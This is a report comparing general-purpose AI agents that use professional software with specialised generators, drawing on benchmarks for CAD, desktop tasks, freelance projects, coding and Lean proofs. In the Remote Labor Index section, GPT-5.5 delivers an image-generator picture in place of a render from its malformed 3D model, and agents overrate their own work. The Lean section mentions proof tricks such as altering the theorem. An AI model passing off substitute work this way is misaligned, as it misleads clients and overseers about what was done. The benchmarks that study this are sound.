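# General-purpose AI agents using professional software, compared with specialised generative models

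## Two ways for AI to make things: generating the result or operating the tool

Artificial intelligence can make a picture, a machine part, a song, a computer program or a protein in two ways. In the first, a *specialised generator*, a model trained for a single kind of output, produces the finished thing directly. Examples include text-to-3D models, music models and protein-structure models. In the second, a *general-purpose model* operates *expert tools*, the software that human experts use. A general-purpose model is a large model trained on broad data for many kinds of task, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Expert tools include compilers, Photoshop, audio workstations, computer-aided design (CAD) programs and the software libraries that professionals call from their own scripts. A general-purpose model becomes a *general agent* when it works in a loop, taking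 an action through software and reading the result before it acts again.

### One bracket, two routes

Someone who wants a small metal bracket with two 6 mm holes can give a specialised 3D generator a written description or a picture of one. The generator returns a *mesh*, a surface made of small triangles. *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such generator, TRELLIS.2, which turns a picture into a textured object in about 3 seconds at its coarsest setting and about a minute at its finest, on one data-centre chip.

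The mesh will probably look like a bracket, but the file doesn't define a hole or record its 6 mm size. It only contains triangles, some of which may curve around a gap. That gap may measure 6 mm or 5.7 mm, or it may be missing. In *InstructMesh*, Faruqi, Katary and colleagues (2026) used TRELLIS, the predecessor of that generator, to rebuild 120 popular printable objects from pictures. Nearly half of the copies lacked an opening that the object needed. The researchers attribute such flaws to training that rewards a plausible look over usable geometry.

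A general agent makes the bracket by operating design software, much as a draughtsman would. The agent in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) starts with a blueprint listing the part's requirements. It then writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for describing solid parts, and runs it to get a CAD file. Other software renders the part from 21 angles, including close-ups and x-ray cuts, and returns the images with the results of validity checks. Once the agent reports that the design is ready, a simulation calculates the stresses in the part. After each round of feedback, the agent can revise the program and run it again. For the bracket, the program would set a hole diameter of 6, draw a plate, give it thickness and cut two holes. If a render shows one hole too close to the edge, the agent moves it.

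If the customer now wants 8 mm holes, someone can change a 6 to an 8 in the program, and the CAD software rebuilds the part with everything else unchanged. The mesh has no such number to change. *Arko-T* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example: a text-to-3D system can produce a photorealistic bracket from one sentence, but "no engineer can change the hole spacing in the result". The user can prompt again for a new bracket, but Faruqi and colleagues point out that a new prompt often fixes one thing and alters another. The user can also edit the mesh in software such as Blender, which takes skill.

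As a middle course, Faruqi and colleagues built a tool that lets a user paint the faulty region of a generated object, describe the change and have the generator redo the shape, for instance to open the sealed top of a mug. However, the tool edits a coarse grid of 64 cells per side. On a bracket 100 mm long, each cell measures about 1.6 mm, but widening a hole from 6 to 8 mm moves its edge by only 1 mm, so such a repair probably could not produce the new size accurately. *Prox-E* (2026), also on editing 3D shapes, describes precise structural editing as an unresolved challenge.

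The CadQuery program is the bracket's *editable source*, meaning the structured file behind a result (code, a CAD feature tree, image layers, audio tracks) rather than the final pixels, mesh or waveform. Wang and colleagues list five things that a CAD source should hold: the features (holes, ribs, rounded edges), the named dimensions, the constraints among them, the order of construction, and the attachments that tie each feature to a particular face. A mesh holds none of these. A boundary representation, the format in which CAD programs usually exchange finished solids, keeps the exact surfaces but drops the named dimensions and the construction history. An agent that hands over only the exported solid therefore loses much of its advantage.

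Specialised generators can produce editable source too. Arko-T, the specialised generator built by Wang and colleagues, outputs a CAD program with the dimensions in a block at the top. Fabbaloo's *Natural Language Mechanical Design* (2026), a trade-press report on an agent working in CAD software, claims that no other AI system for 3D models could attempt a hole of a set size in a set place. That is fair about mesh generators, but Arko-T can attempt such a hole. The bracket example involves two differences that are easy to confuse: whether the system can inspect and correct its work, and whether it delivers a mesh or a program.

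### How a specialised generator works

A specialised generator learns from many examples of one type of output. Most of them use one of two techniques, diffusion or token prediction.

*Direct3D-V3* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, which turns random noise into a 3D shape. The training data are 3D shapes, each converted to a grid of tiny cubes. Each cube stores its distance to the nearest surface, with a sign that separates inside from outside. Training adds random noise to these distances and adjusts the network until it can recover the clean values, given a picture of the object. To make a new shape, a preliminary model predicts which blocks of the grid the surface should pass through. The system fills those blocks with noise, and the network removes it over a series of steps, guided by the user's picture. The standard Marching Cubes algorithm then traces where the distance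 is zero and outputs the surface as triangles. Most 3D generators, including TRELLIS.2, run diffusion on a compressed version of the shape and then decompress the result. Wu and colleagues skip the compression because it loses fine detail.

Token prediction suits outputs that form a sequence, such as code. The model writes one small piece (a *token*) at a time, choosing each based on the request and everything written so far. Wang and colleagues built one such model, Arko-T, by further training a small general model with 4 billion parameters, first on CAD documentation and then on about 1.3 million CAD programs, each paired with a description. They ran every program beforehand and kept only those that produced a valid solid. General-purpose models also predict tokens, so "specialised" refers to a model's training data and purpose, not its mechanism.

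Both techniques are normally used for *single-shot generation*, producing an output in one pass without running, inspecting or correcting it. Diffusion takes many internal steps, but nobody measures the bracket between them. Wu and colleagues offer a partial exception, an optional mode that renders the half-finished shape and adjusts it towards the input picture. However, a picture doesn't specify dimensions such as a diameter.

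### The agent loop

A model on its own only outputs text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, a model without tools lists the steps and the user carries them out. To carry them out itself, the model needs a *harness*, the program around it that gives it tools, passes back results and limits what it may do.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a final message or a *tool call*, such as a request to run a command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The growing prompt is the model's record of what it has done, but the model can take in only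 a limited amount of text at once. A job may need hundreds of calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the same loop as mathematics. Let q be the task and h the history of everything the agent has observed and done. The model chooses an action a on the basis of q and h. The software S takes its current state s and the action, and returns a new state and a new observation:

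(s′, o′) = S(s, a)

The new observation is added to the history, and the model chooses another action. In the bracket example, s is the CAD document, a might be "cut a hole here", and o′ is a picture of the part or an error message.

Much depends on what o′ contains. A render can show that a hole is missing, but it is unlikely to show that a hole measures 6.3 mm when the customer asked for 6 mm. To catch that error, the agent needs a *checker*, meaning anything that tests a result automatically, such as a compiler, a proof checker, the geometry engine of a CAD program or a laboratory assay. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026), the model writes geometric tests alongside its CAD code, then runs and revises both. The tests improved the results, while renders from several angles did not.

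### Three ways into the software

An agent can reach an application through the screen, through scripts and commands, or through a connector.

With screen control, the harness sends the model a screenshot and the model returns clicks, drags and keystrokes. This works with any application that has a window, including those that offer no programmatic access, as *ClawGUI* (2026) points out. The screen also shows cues that a command line lacks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions greyed-out buttons and coloured warnings. The drawback is that the agent has to get many small actions right, such as finding the right menu, clicking the right spot and remembering the confirmation box, and one mistake can spoil the rest.

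Agents can also operate software through scripts and command lines instead of the screen. Willison (2026), in *Using Blender with coding agents on macOS*, had a coding agent build a scene of a pelican on a bicycle through Blender's Python interface. Willison asked for improvements in two short follow-up messages, and notes that agents working this way can leave a file that a person can open and edit in Blender. One command can replace many clicks, and a failed command usually returns an explicit error. But the application has to offer commands that cover the job. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents the same 440 desktop tasks through either the screen alone or a fixed set of commands alone, then examined 80 failures of each kind. More than nine in ten of the command failures came from commands that were missing or did not work as described. The screen failures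 came from agents that got lost in menus or made mistakes in long procedures. Zhou and colleagues did not let the agents write their own code to get around a missing command, so the result applies more to ready-made command sets than to scripting in general. *CLI-Anything* (2026), the source of those command sets, argues for more of them because professional applications already contain file formats, renderers and internal commands that developers could open to agents.

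Agents can also combine the two methods. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code that operates the interface, so that one call can include several clicks along with a loop or a condition.

A *connector* is an interface through which an agent sends commands to an application. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, its clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs. It contains one or more clients, and each client sends requests to a server, which is a program connected to the outside software. A request names a tool and its arguments. The sample request in the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". A CAD server might offer a tool that cuts a hole, with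 a diameter and a position as arguments. In the July version, each request contains all the information needed to process it. To keep track of which document the agent has open, the server issues an identifier, which the model includes in its next call.

In *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, Krenisky (2026) describes Autodesk's connector for its CAD program Fusion as a new layer on the program's existing scripting interface. According to Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026), Claude can use the connector to create, change and inspect geometry in a live session if the user has installed Fusion and turned on the server. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions, so it doesn't have to work out the commands itself. A connector can also work with models from more than one company, as the one from Blender's developers does.

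The weakness of connectors is that the agent can do only what the connector's author exposed, which varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) announced connectors for both Blender and Ableton, maker of the audio workstation Live. The Blender connector opens the program's Python interface, while the Ableton connector supplies product documentation for answering questions, so the musician still has to operate Live. Connectors can also fall outside the harness's protections. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

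How much the choice of interface matters seems to depend mostly on whether both interfaces offer the same operations. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave an agent the same operations as on-screen controls and as direct commands, the scores differed by at most four points on each of four tasks. The difference can be large when the commands leave out some operations, as they did for Zhou and colleagues.

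### Three comparisons that look alike

"General AI beats specialised AI", or the reverse, can refer to three quite different experiments.

In a *single-shot comparison*, a general-purpose model answers in one pass and competes with a specialised generator. The test of Arko-T is close to this. Wang and colleagues asked seven general-purpose models to write CAD programs and allowed up to three retries when a program failed to run, but no model could see or measure the part it had made. A general-purpose model that loses under these conditions might still win if it could work in CAD software.

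An *agent comparison* gives the general-purpose model that chance. It tests a general agent with expert tools against a specialised generator, as in the bracket example. This comparison is the harder one to make fair, because the agent may spend an hour on a part that the generator finishes in seconds.

A *hybrid comparison* compares a *hybrid system*, a general agent that calls specialised generators among its tools, with either an agent without them or a generator alone. Hybrids are easy to overlook. In Aggarwal and Welleck's video task, the general-purpose agent only clicked on the right objects and reviewed the outcome, while SAM3, a specialised model for outlining objects, drew the outlines and carried them from frame to frame. Aggarwal and Welleck present their competition entries as evidence for generalist agents, but a good score for such a system counts in favour of both kinds of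 model.

Every result from here on carries one of these three labels.

### The question and two expectations

This report compares how well the two routes work for different kinds of things, such as programs, machine parts, 3D scenes, edited photographs, music and proteins. The comparison includes whether the result meets the request, how much time and money it takes, and whether someone can still edit its details, such as changing a 6 to an 8.

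Aggarwal and Welleck observe that general-purpose models have increasingly replaced specialised ones in many areas of AI. They expect the same for agents that act in physical spaces, and eventually a single model that writes code, solves mathematics problems, operates computers and controls robots. If that pattern extends to making things, the same model will also design the bracket, using ordinary CAD software.

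The opposite expectation is that specialised models will keep pace and cost much less. Wang and colleagues conclude from their tests that a moderately sized model with focused training can match the leading general-purpose models at producing structured CAD designs, at roughly a tenth of the price. On this view, specialised models will continue to design parts such as the bracket.

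## How well general agents handle desktop software and paid projects

A general agent has to be able to use the software before it can compete with a specialised generator. Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, measure that skill by comparing an agent's work with an answer key or a human professional's work. None of them compares agents with specialised generators, so the labels single-shot, agent and hybrid comparison don't apply.

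### Three tests of software use

ScreenSpot-Pro is the narrowest of the three. The model receives a screenshot of a professional application and a short instruction, and has to point to the right button or menu. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the target. The model doesn't have to plan or remember earlier steps.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 long tasks on a working desktop. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, look up employee details in an older report and fill in an outdated web form. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim. If evidence is missing, the agent should ask the user, played by another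 AI model. Other tasks involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models.

When the agent stops, scripts check the final files and application states against a list of requirements, averaging 27 per task. AI judges assess what scripts can't easily check, such as the look of an edited picture, and account for about 12% of the total score. The test has a *partial score*, which gives credit for each requirement met, and a *full completion* measure, which counts only tasks that meet every requirement.

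*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more professions. More than 250 experts helped build the test, mostly by contributing projects they had already completed at work. The tasks span 55 fields and include circuit-board layout, architectural modelling and visual effects. The agent can use the screen, the command line and its own code in any combination. Scripts compare most results with a hidden reference solution. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For instance, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is.

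### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's best model for computer use. It gives these scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models from Anthropic:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
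|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | – | 87.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

Astra is also faster than Sol, taking roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with roughly 75 for Sol. Its gain over Sol is largest on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the share of wrong answers fell by about two thirds. Astra's lead over Opus 5 on the longer tasks is only two to four points.

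The OSWorld 2.0 scores cover only the tasks that run without internet access. OpenAI's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is harder to interpret because it does not match the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Astra fully passes 42.6% of 122 tasks there and averages 73.1% with partial credit, so OpenAI must have used different tasks, settings or scoring. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest full-pass rate on the leaderboard at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% each. The leaderboard does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

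Even so, progress has been fast. When Sun and colleagues published the test in June 2026, the best agent passed 24% of a somewhat different set of tasks, and no agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest.

OpenAI's post for businesses, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes how its staff used Astra and Codex to turn three hours of multi-camera footage into a promotional video. It doesn't specify how much of the editing the staff did themselves.

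### Partial credit and finished work

Agents' full-completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 are much lower than their partial scores. Claude Opus 5 has the best full-completion rate that Snorkel AI lists, at 44.3%, and a partial score of 70.2%. It therefore gets at least one thing wrong on more than half of the tasks. The gap was wider in June, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

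Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If an agent meets each of a task's n requirements independently with probability p, its chance of meeting all of them is pⁿ. With 27 requirements and p = 0.9, that chance is about 6%. The agent would need a p of about 0.975 to complete half of its tasks. In practice, mistakes cluster in certain tasks, so agents complete more tasks than the formula predicts. But a client who needs every requirement met will still see a much worse result than the partial score suggests.

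Skill at clicking doesn't close this gap. XLANG Lab found that the agents it tested could generally operate the interface and write code, but failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In a task much like the bracket example, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a plausible support bracket in FreeCAD, a free CAD program, but got the exact geometry wrong.

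Later systems may forget less. OpenAI explains in Astra's launch post that the shortened history Codex normally keeps can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the full record of its earlier work, though this feature was experimental at launch.

Agents also tend to avoid the software they are supposed to use. Sun and colleagues report that 34% of the public tasks name a graphical application as the main tool, but most agents rarely used the graphical interface and wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues also classified failures from Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a script.

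Such a shortcut can leave the user without an editable source. One OSWorld 2.0 task required an animated transition in a presentation program, but GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames. In a video task, it aimed for a similar-looking video and neglected the editing timeline. Both results are as hard to adjust as the triangle mesh in the bracket example.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether an agent's work is good enough for a customer to pay for. It contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include 3D modelling, CAD, architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project, and more than 100 hours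 on some, and charged a median of $200.

The agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, partly because the flaws were often obvious.

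In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies in 15%. Some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video where the client wanted 8 minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a video game, a vocal track separated from its accompaniment, logos, and interactive charts.

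Scores have risen about eightfold since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 17.92%.

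Better models explain only part of the increase. In 2025, each piece of work cost $2.34 on average to generate, and one of the harnesses stopped after an hour by default. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender, FreeCAD and the audio editor Audacity. It added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found this useful because agents are too optimistic about their own work. It hasn't yet measured how much of the improvement came from the extra money and time.

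The July examples also show how the remaining failures have changed. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. A client would still have rejected it. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of its 3D model, which was untextured and malformed.

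Spotting that fake requires opening the 3D file, which is why the Center still relies on human evaluators. It built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall score for older models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it was useful for tracking relative progress but not for estimating how much of the work a client would accept. An agent that can't inspect a 3D scene properly will also miss such faults when it checks its own work.

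### Long jobs and hard jobs

In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, agents were less likely to fully complete longer tasks, and the models that XLANG Lab plotted completed none of the tasks that took people more than 163 minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, however, agents' success doesn't fall as the professional's working time increases.

The explanation is probably the kind of work that takes up the hours. XLANG Lab designed its tasks so that later steps depend on earlier ones, and one forgotten detail can spoil the result. A freelancer may spend ten hours on drawing or coding that a model can do in minutes. Agents still cannot do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. Of the XLANG Lab tasks that people could finish within half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, which struggled to close a moving pop-up or check an edited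 video by eye. How long a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

A high score also wouldn't mean that an agent could replace the professional. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on the Remote Labor Index. But they note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole.

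### Specialised generators as helpers

A specialised generator couldn't have completed most of these projects alone. The bathroom client, for example, supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures. An image generator could have made only the pictures.

Some of the agents in the 2025 tests were hybrid systems. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of GPT-5 could call separate models for images, speech and video, and were instructed to do so where needed. An accepted logo may therefore owe as much to the image generator as to the agent. The generators also contributed to some failures. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies between files especially where agents had used generation tools. A generator can easily change a house when it draws each view afresh, whereas rendering every view from one 3D model keeps the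 house the same.

The two results for GPT-5 come closest to a hybrid comparison. It completed 1.7% of the projects with the command line and the three generators, and 0.8% with screen control and no such generators. The difference is two projects, and the interface changed along with the tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the generators helped.

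## Computer programs and machine-checked proofs

Specialised and general-purpose models have competed longest in programming. Both produce code that people can edit directly, so neither has the editing advantage that a CAD program has over a mesh. The main differences to compare are whether the code works and how much time and money it takes. This section also covers mathematical proof, because mathematicians can now write proofs as code and have a computer check them.

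### AlphaCode

AlphaCode, a specialised generator, was the first AI system to compete at the level of a typical programming contest entrant. A contest problem is about a page of text with a few sample inputs and outputs, and a submitted program must pass hidden tests within a time limit. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained the model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on solutions to contest problems. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, by OpenAI's later account. Ordinary software ran them on the sample inputs and discarded those with wrong answers. It then grouped the remaining programs by whether their outputs matched, and submitted at most ten.

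If each program is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at one in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct program, and probably about ten. The difficulty is finding them. Ten programs picked at random from the 100,000 would include a correct one only about once in a thousand problems, so AlphaCode depended heavily on its filter. Sampling also doesn't help with problems that are too hard for the model, where p is practically zero.

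In simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%. AlphaCode in effect generated each program in a single attempt, then applied an automatic filter. The model didn't receive the results of running its programs, so it couldn't repair one that was nearly right.

### Hand-built strategy and learned checking

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-built strategy of this kind with a general-purpose model that checks its own work. OpenAI had trained its general-purpose model o1 to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming, added a selection strategy designed for the contest, and called the result o1-ioi.

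OpenAI's researchers split each problem into its scored subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote code to generate random test inputs and check that they were valid. The system grouped programs whose outputs matched on every test input, then ranked the groups using a learned quality score and the errors their programs made on the tests. The researchers had tuned the weights used in the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

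In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156. A gold medal took about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had written enough good programs for gold, but the strategy didn't find them within 50 tries.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, the successor to o1, without the contest strategy. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs from the full text, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. The model now did much of the checking itself. On hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. It developed this routine during training, without anyone programming it.

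Ratings on Codeforces, which work much like chess ratings, separate the contributions:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra coding training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection strategy | 2214 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 |

The simple test filter added more than twice as much as the extra coding training. Moving to o3 added more than either, but o3 was a later model with more training of every kind. The comparison shows that a stronger general-purpose model did not need the hand-built strategy, but not that such strategies are useless.

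These selection methods still helped weaker models a year later. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) sampled many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them in rotation, much as o1-ioi had. This brought gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Good selection can partly make up for a weaker model if the user has enough computing power for the extra work.

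OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the top programming contest for universities, and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported that year. A system built specifically for contests cannot beat a perfect score, so longer tasks on real software are now more informative tests.

### How a coding agent works

Real software usually sits in a *repository*, a folder that holds a project's source files, its tests and a record of every change. Suppose a booking program rejects 29 February 2028 as an invalid date. A coding agent first searches the repository for the code that validates dates. It writes and runs a small test that enters the date, to confirm the failure. It then edits the rule so that every fourth year has a 29 February.

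Next the agent runs the compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the machine. If the agent has misspelt a name, the compiler stops and reports the file and line. Once the program compiles, the agent runs its new test, which passes, and then the project's older tests. One of these fails because the year 1900 is divisible by four but was not a leap year. The agent corrects the rule and runs everything again. Finally it compares its version with the original, removes any leftovers and records the change, which a programmer can review or undo.

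Compilers and tests catch different mistakes. A compiler can't detect a wrong leap-year rule, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, such as the year 1900. Both return precise text within seconds or minutes, which suits a language model far better than a picture of a mechanical part does.

### Current scores

Terminal-Bench tests agents on general command-line work. According to Epoch AI, each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer system and a script that checks the result. In one task, the agent must fit two peaks in a measured graphene spectrum and write their parameters to a file. Version 4.0 set an eight-hour limit per task, removed eight tasks and repaired 19.

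DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, tests agents on 113 long tasks in the repositories of 91 active open-source projects, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training, and the agents work without internet access. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves and doesn't require a particular solution.

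OpenAI published these scores in September 2026:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% |

All six are general-purpose models. Their ranking depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost level with Astra on DeepSWE but solves only a third as many Terminal-Bench tasks. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164 on a combined index of software engineering tests. The highest DeepSWE score in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 79.0%, which Meta reported for its Muse Wonder model in October.

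Test conditions also affect the results. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and Sol 34.4%, practically a tie. On version 4.0, Fable 5 leads by seven points. The longer time limit, repaired tasks and different settings may explain part of that change.

Newer models and harder tests have appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents successors that need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour budget, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language.

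### Models specialised for coding

Several companies also sell models tuned for programming. The history of OpenAI's Codex line, the best-known example, suggests that such tuning can give a real but short-lived advantage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) describes one version as a development of the general-purpose GPT-5.2, improved for long sessions and large rewrites. There's AI For That's *Terminal-Bench Hard* lists developer-reported scores on an earlier version of that benchmark. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 77.3% in February 2026, and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% in March. GPT-5.5, also general-purpose, scored 82.7% in April.

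Unlike AlphaCode, which was a specialised generator, these Codex models are general-purpose models with extra training, and they normally work as agents. The same is true of o1-ioi, though its contest strategy was specialised. A Codex model's success is therefore evidence for both extra training in one field and the agent loop.

Speed and cost are the better reasons to choose a tuned or smaller model. The code editor Cursor, for example, promotes its own coding model, Composer, largely for its speed. A programmer who waits for each answer may prefer a faster, slightly less capable model, especially for small edits that are easy to check.

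General-purpose models are also getting cheaper to run on coding tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. Although Astra's price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, its cost per task was about the same, and it scored two points higher. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost.

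### Trained provers and general agents in Lean

A *proof checker* tests every step of a mathematical proof. In Lean, one of the most popular, the user writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from its logical rules or from results already proved, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and can show what remains to be proved.

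The first strong systems were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a proof line by line, using Lean as it searches through possible next steps. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 write a whole proof at once. Seed-Prover 1.5 is a specialised prover that also works as an agent, because its developers trained it to call Lean repeatedly and use the output.

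*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) compares specialised models with AxProverBase, a deliberately simple general agent. Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training on Lean, proposes a proof and Lean compiles it. If Lean reports errors, the model writes short notes on what it has learned and tries again, up to 50 times. It can also search Mathlib and the web. A second model checks each accepted proof for tricks, such as altering the theorem.

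The table shows the share of theorems proved on four sets of problems. PutnamBench draws on a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. FATE-H and the harder FATE-X cover advanced algebra, and LeanCat covers category theory, the abstract study of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Hilbert is a hybrid system in which a general-purpose model plans the proof and a trained prover fills in parts of it.

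| System | Type | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Trained, whole proofs | 7.1% (1,024 tries) | 3.0% (64 tries) | 0% (64 tries) | 9.0% (32 tries) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Trained, whole proofs | 13.0% (184 tries) | 2.0% (64 tries) | 0% (64 tries) | 5.0% (32 tries) |
| AlphaProof | Trained, step by step | 56% | – | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained agent | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.0% | – |
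| Hilbert | Hybrid | 55.9% (1 run) | – | – | – |
| AxProverBase | General agent | 54.7% (1 run) | 66.0% (1 run) | 24.0% (1 run) | 59.0% (1 run) |

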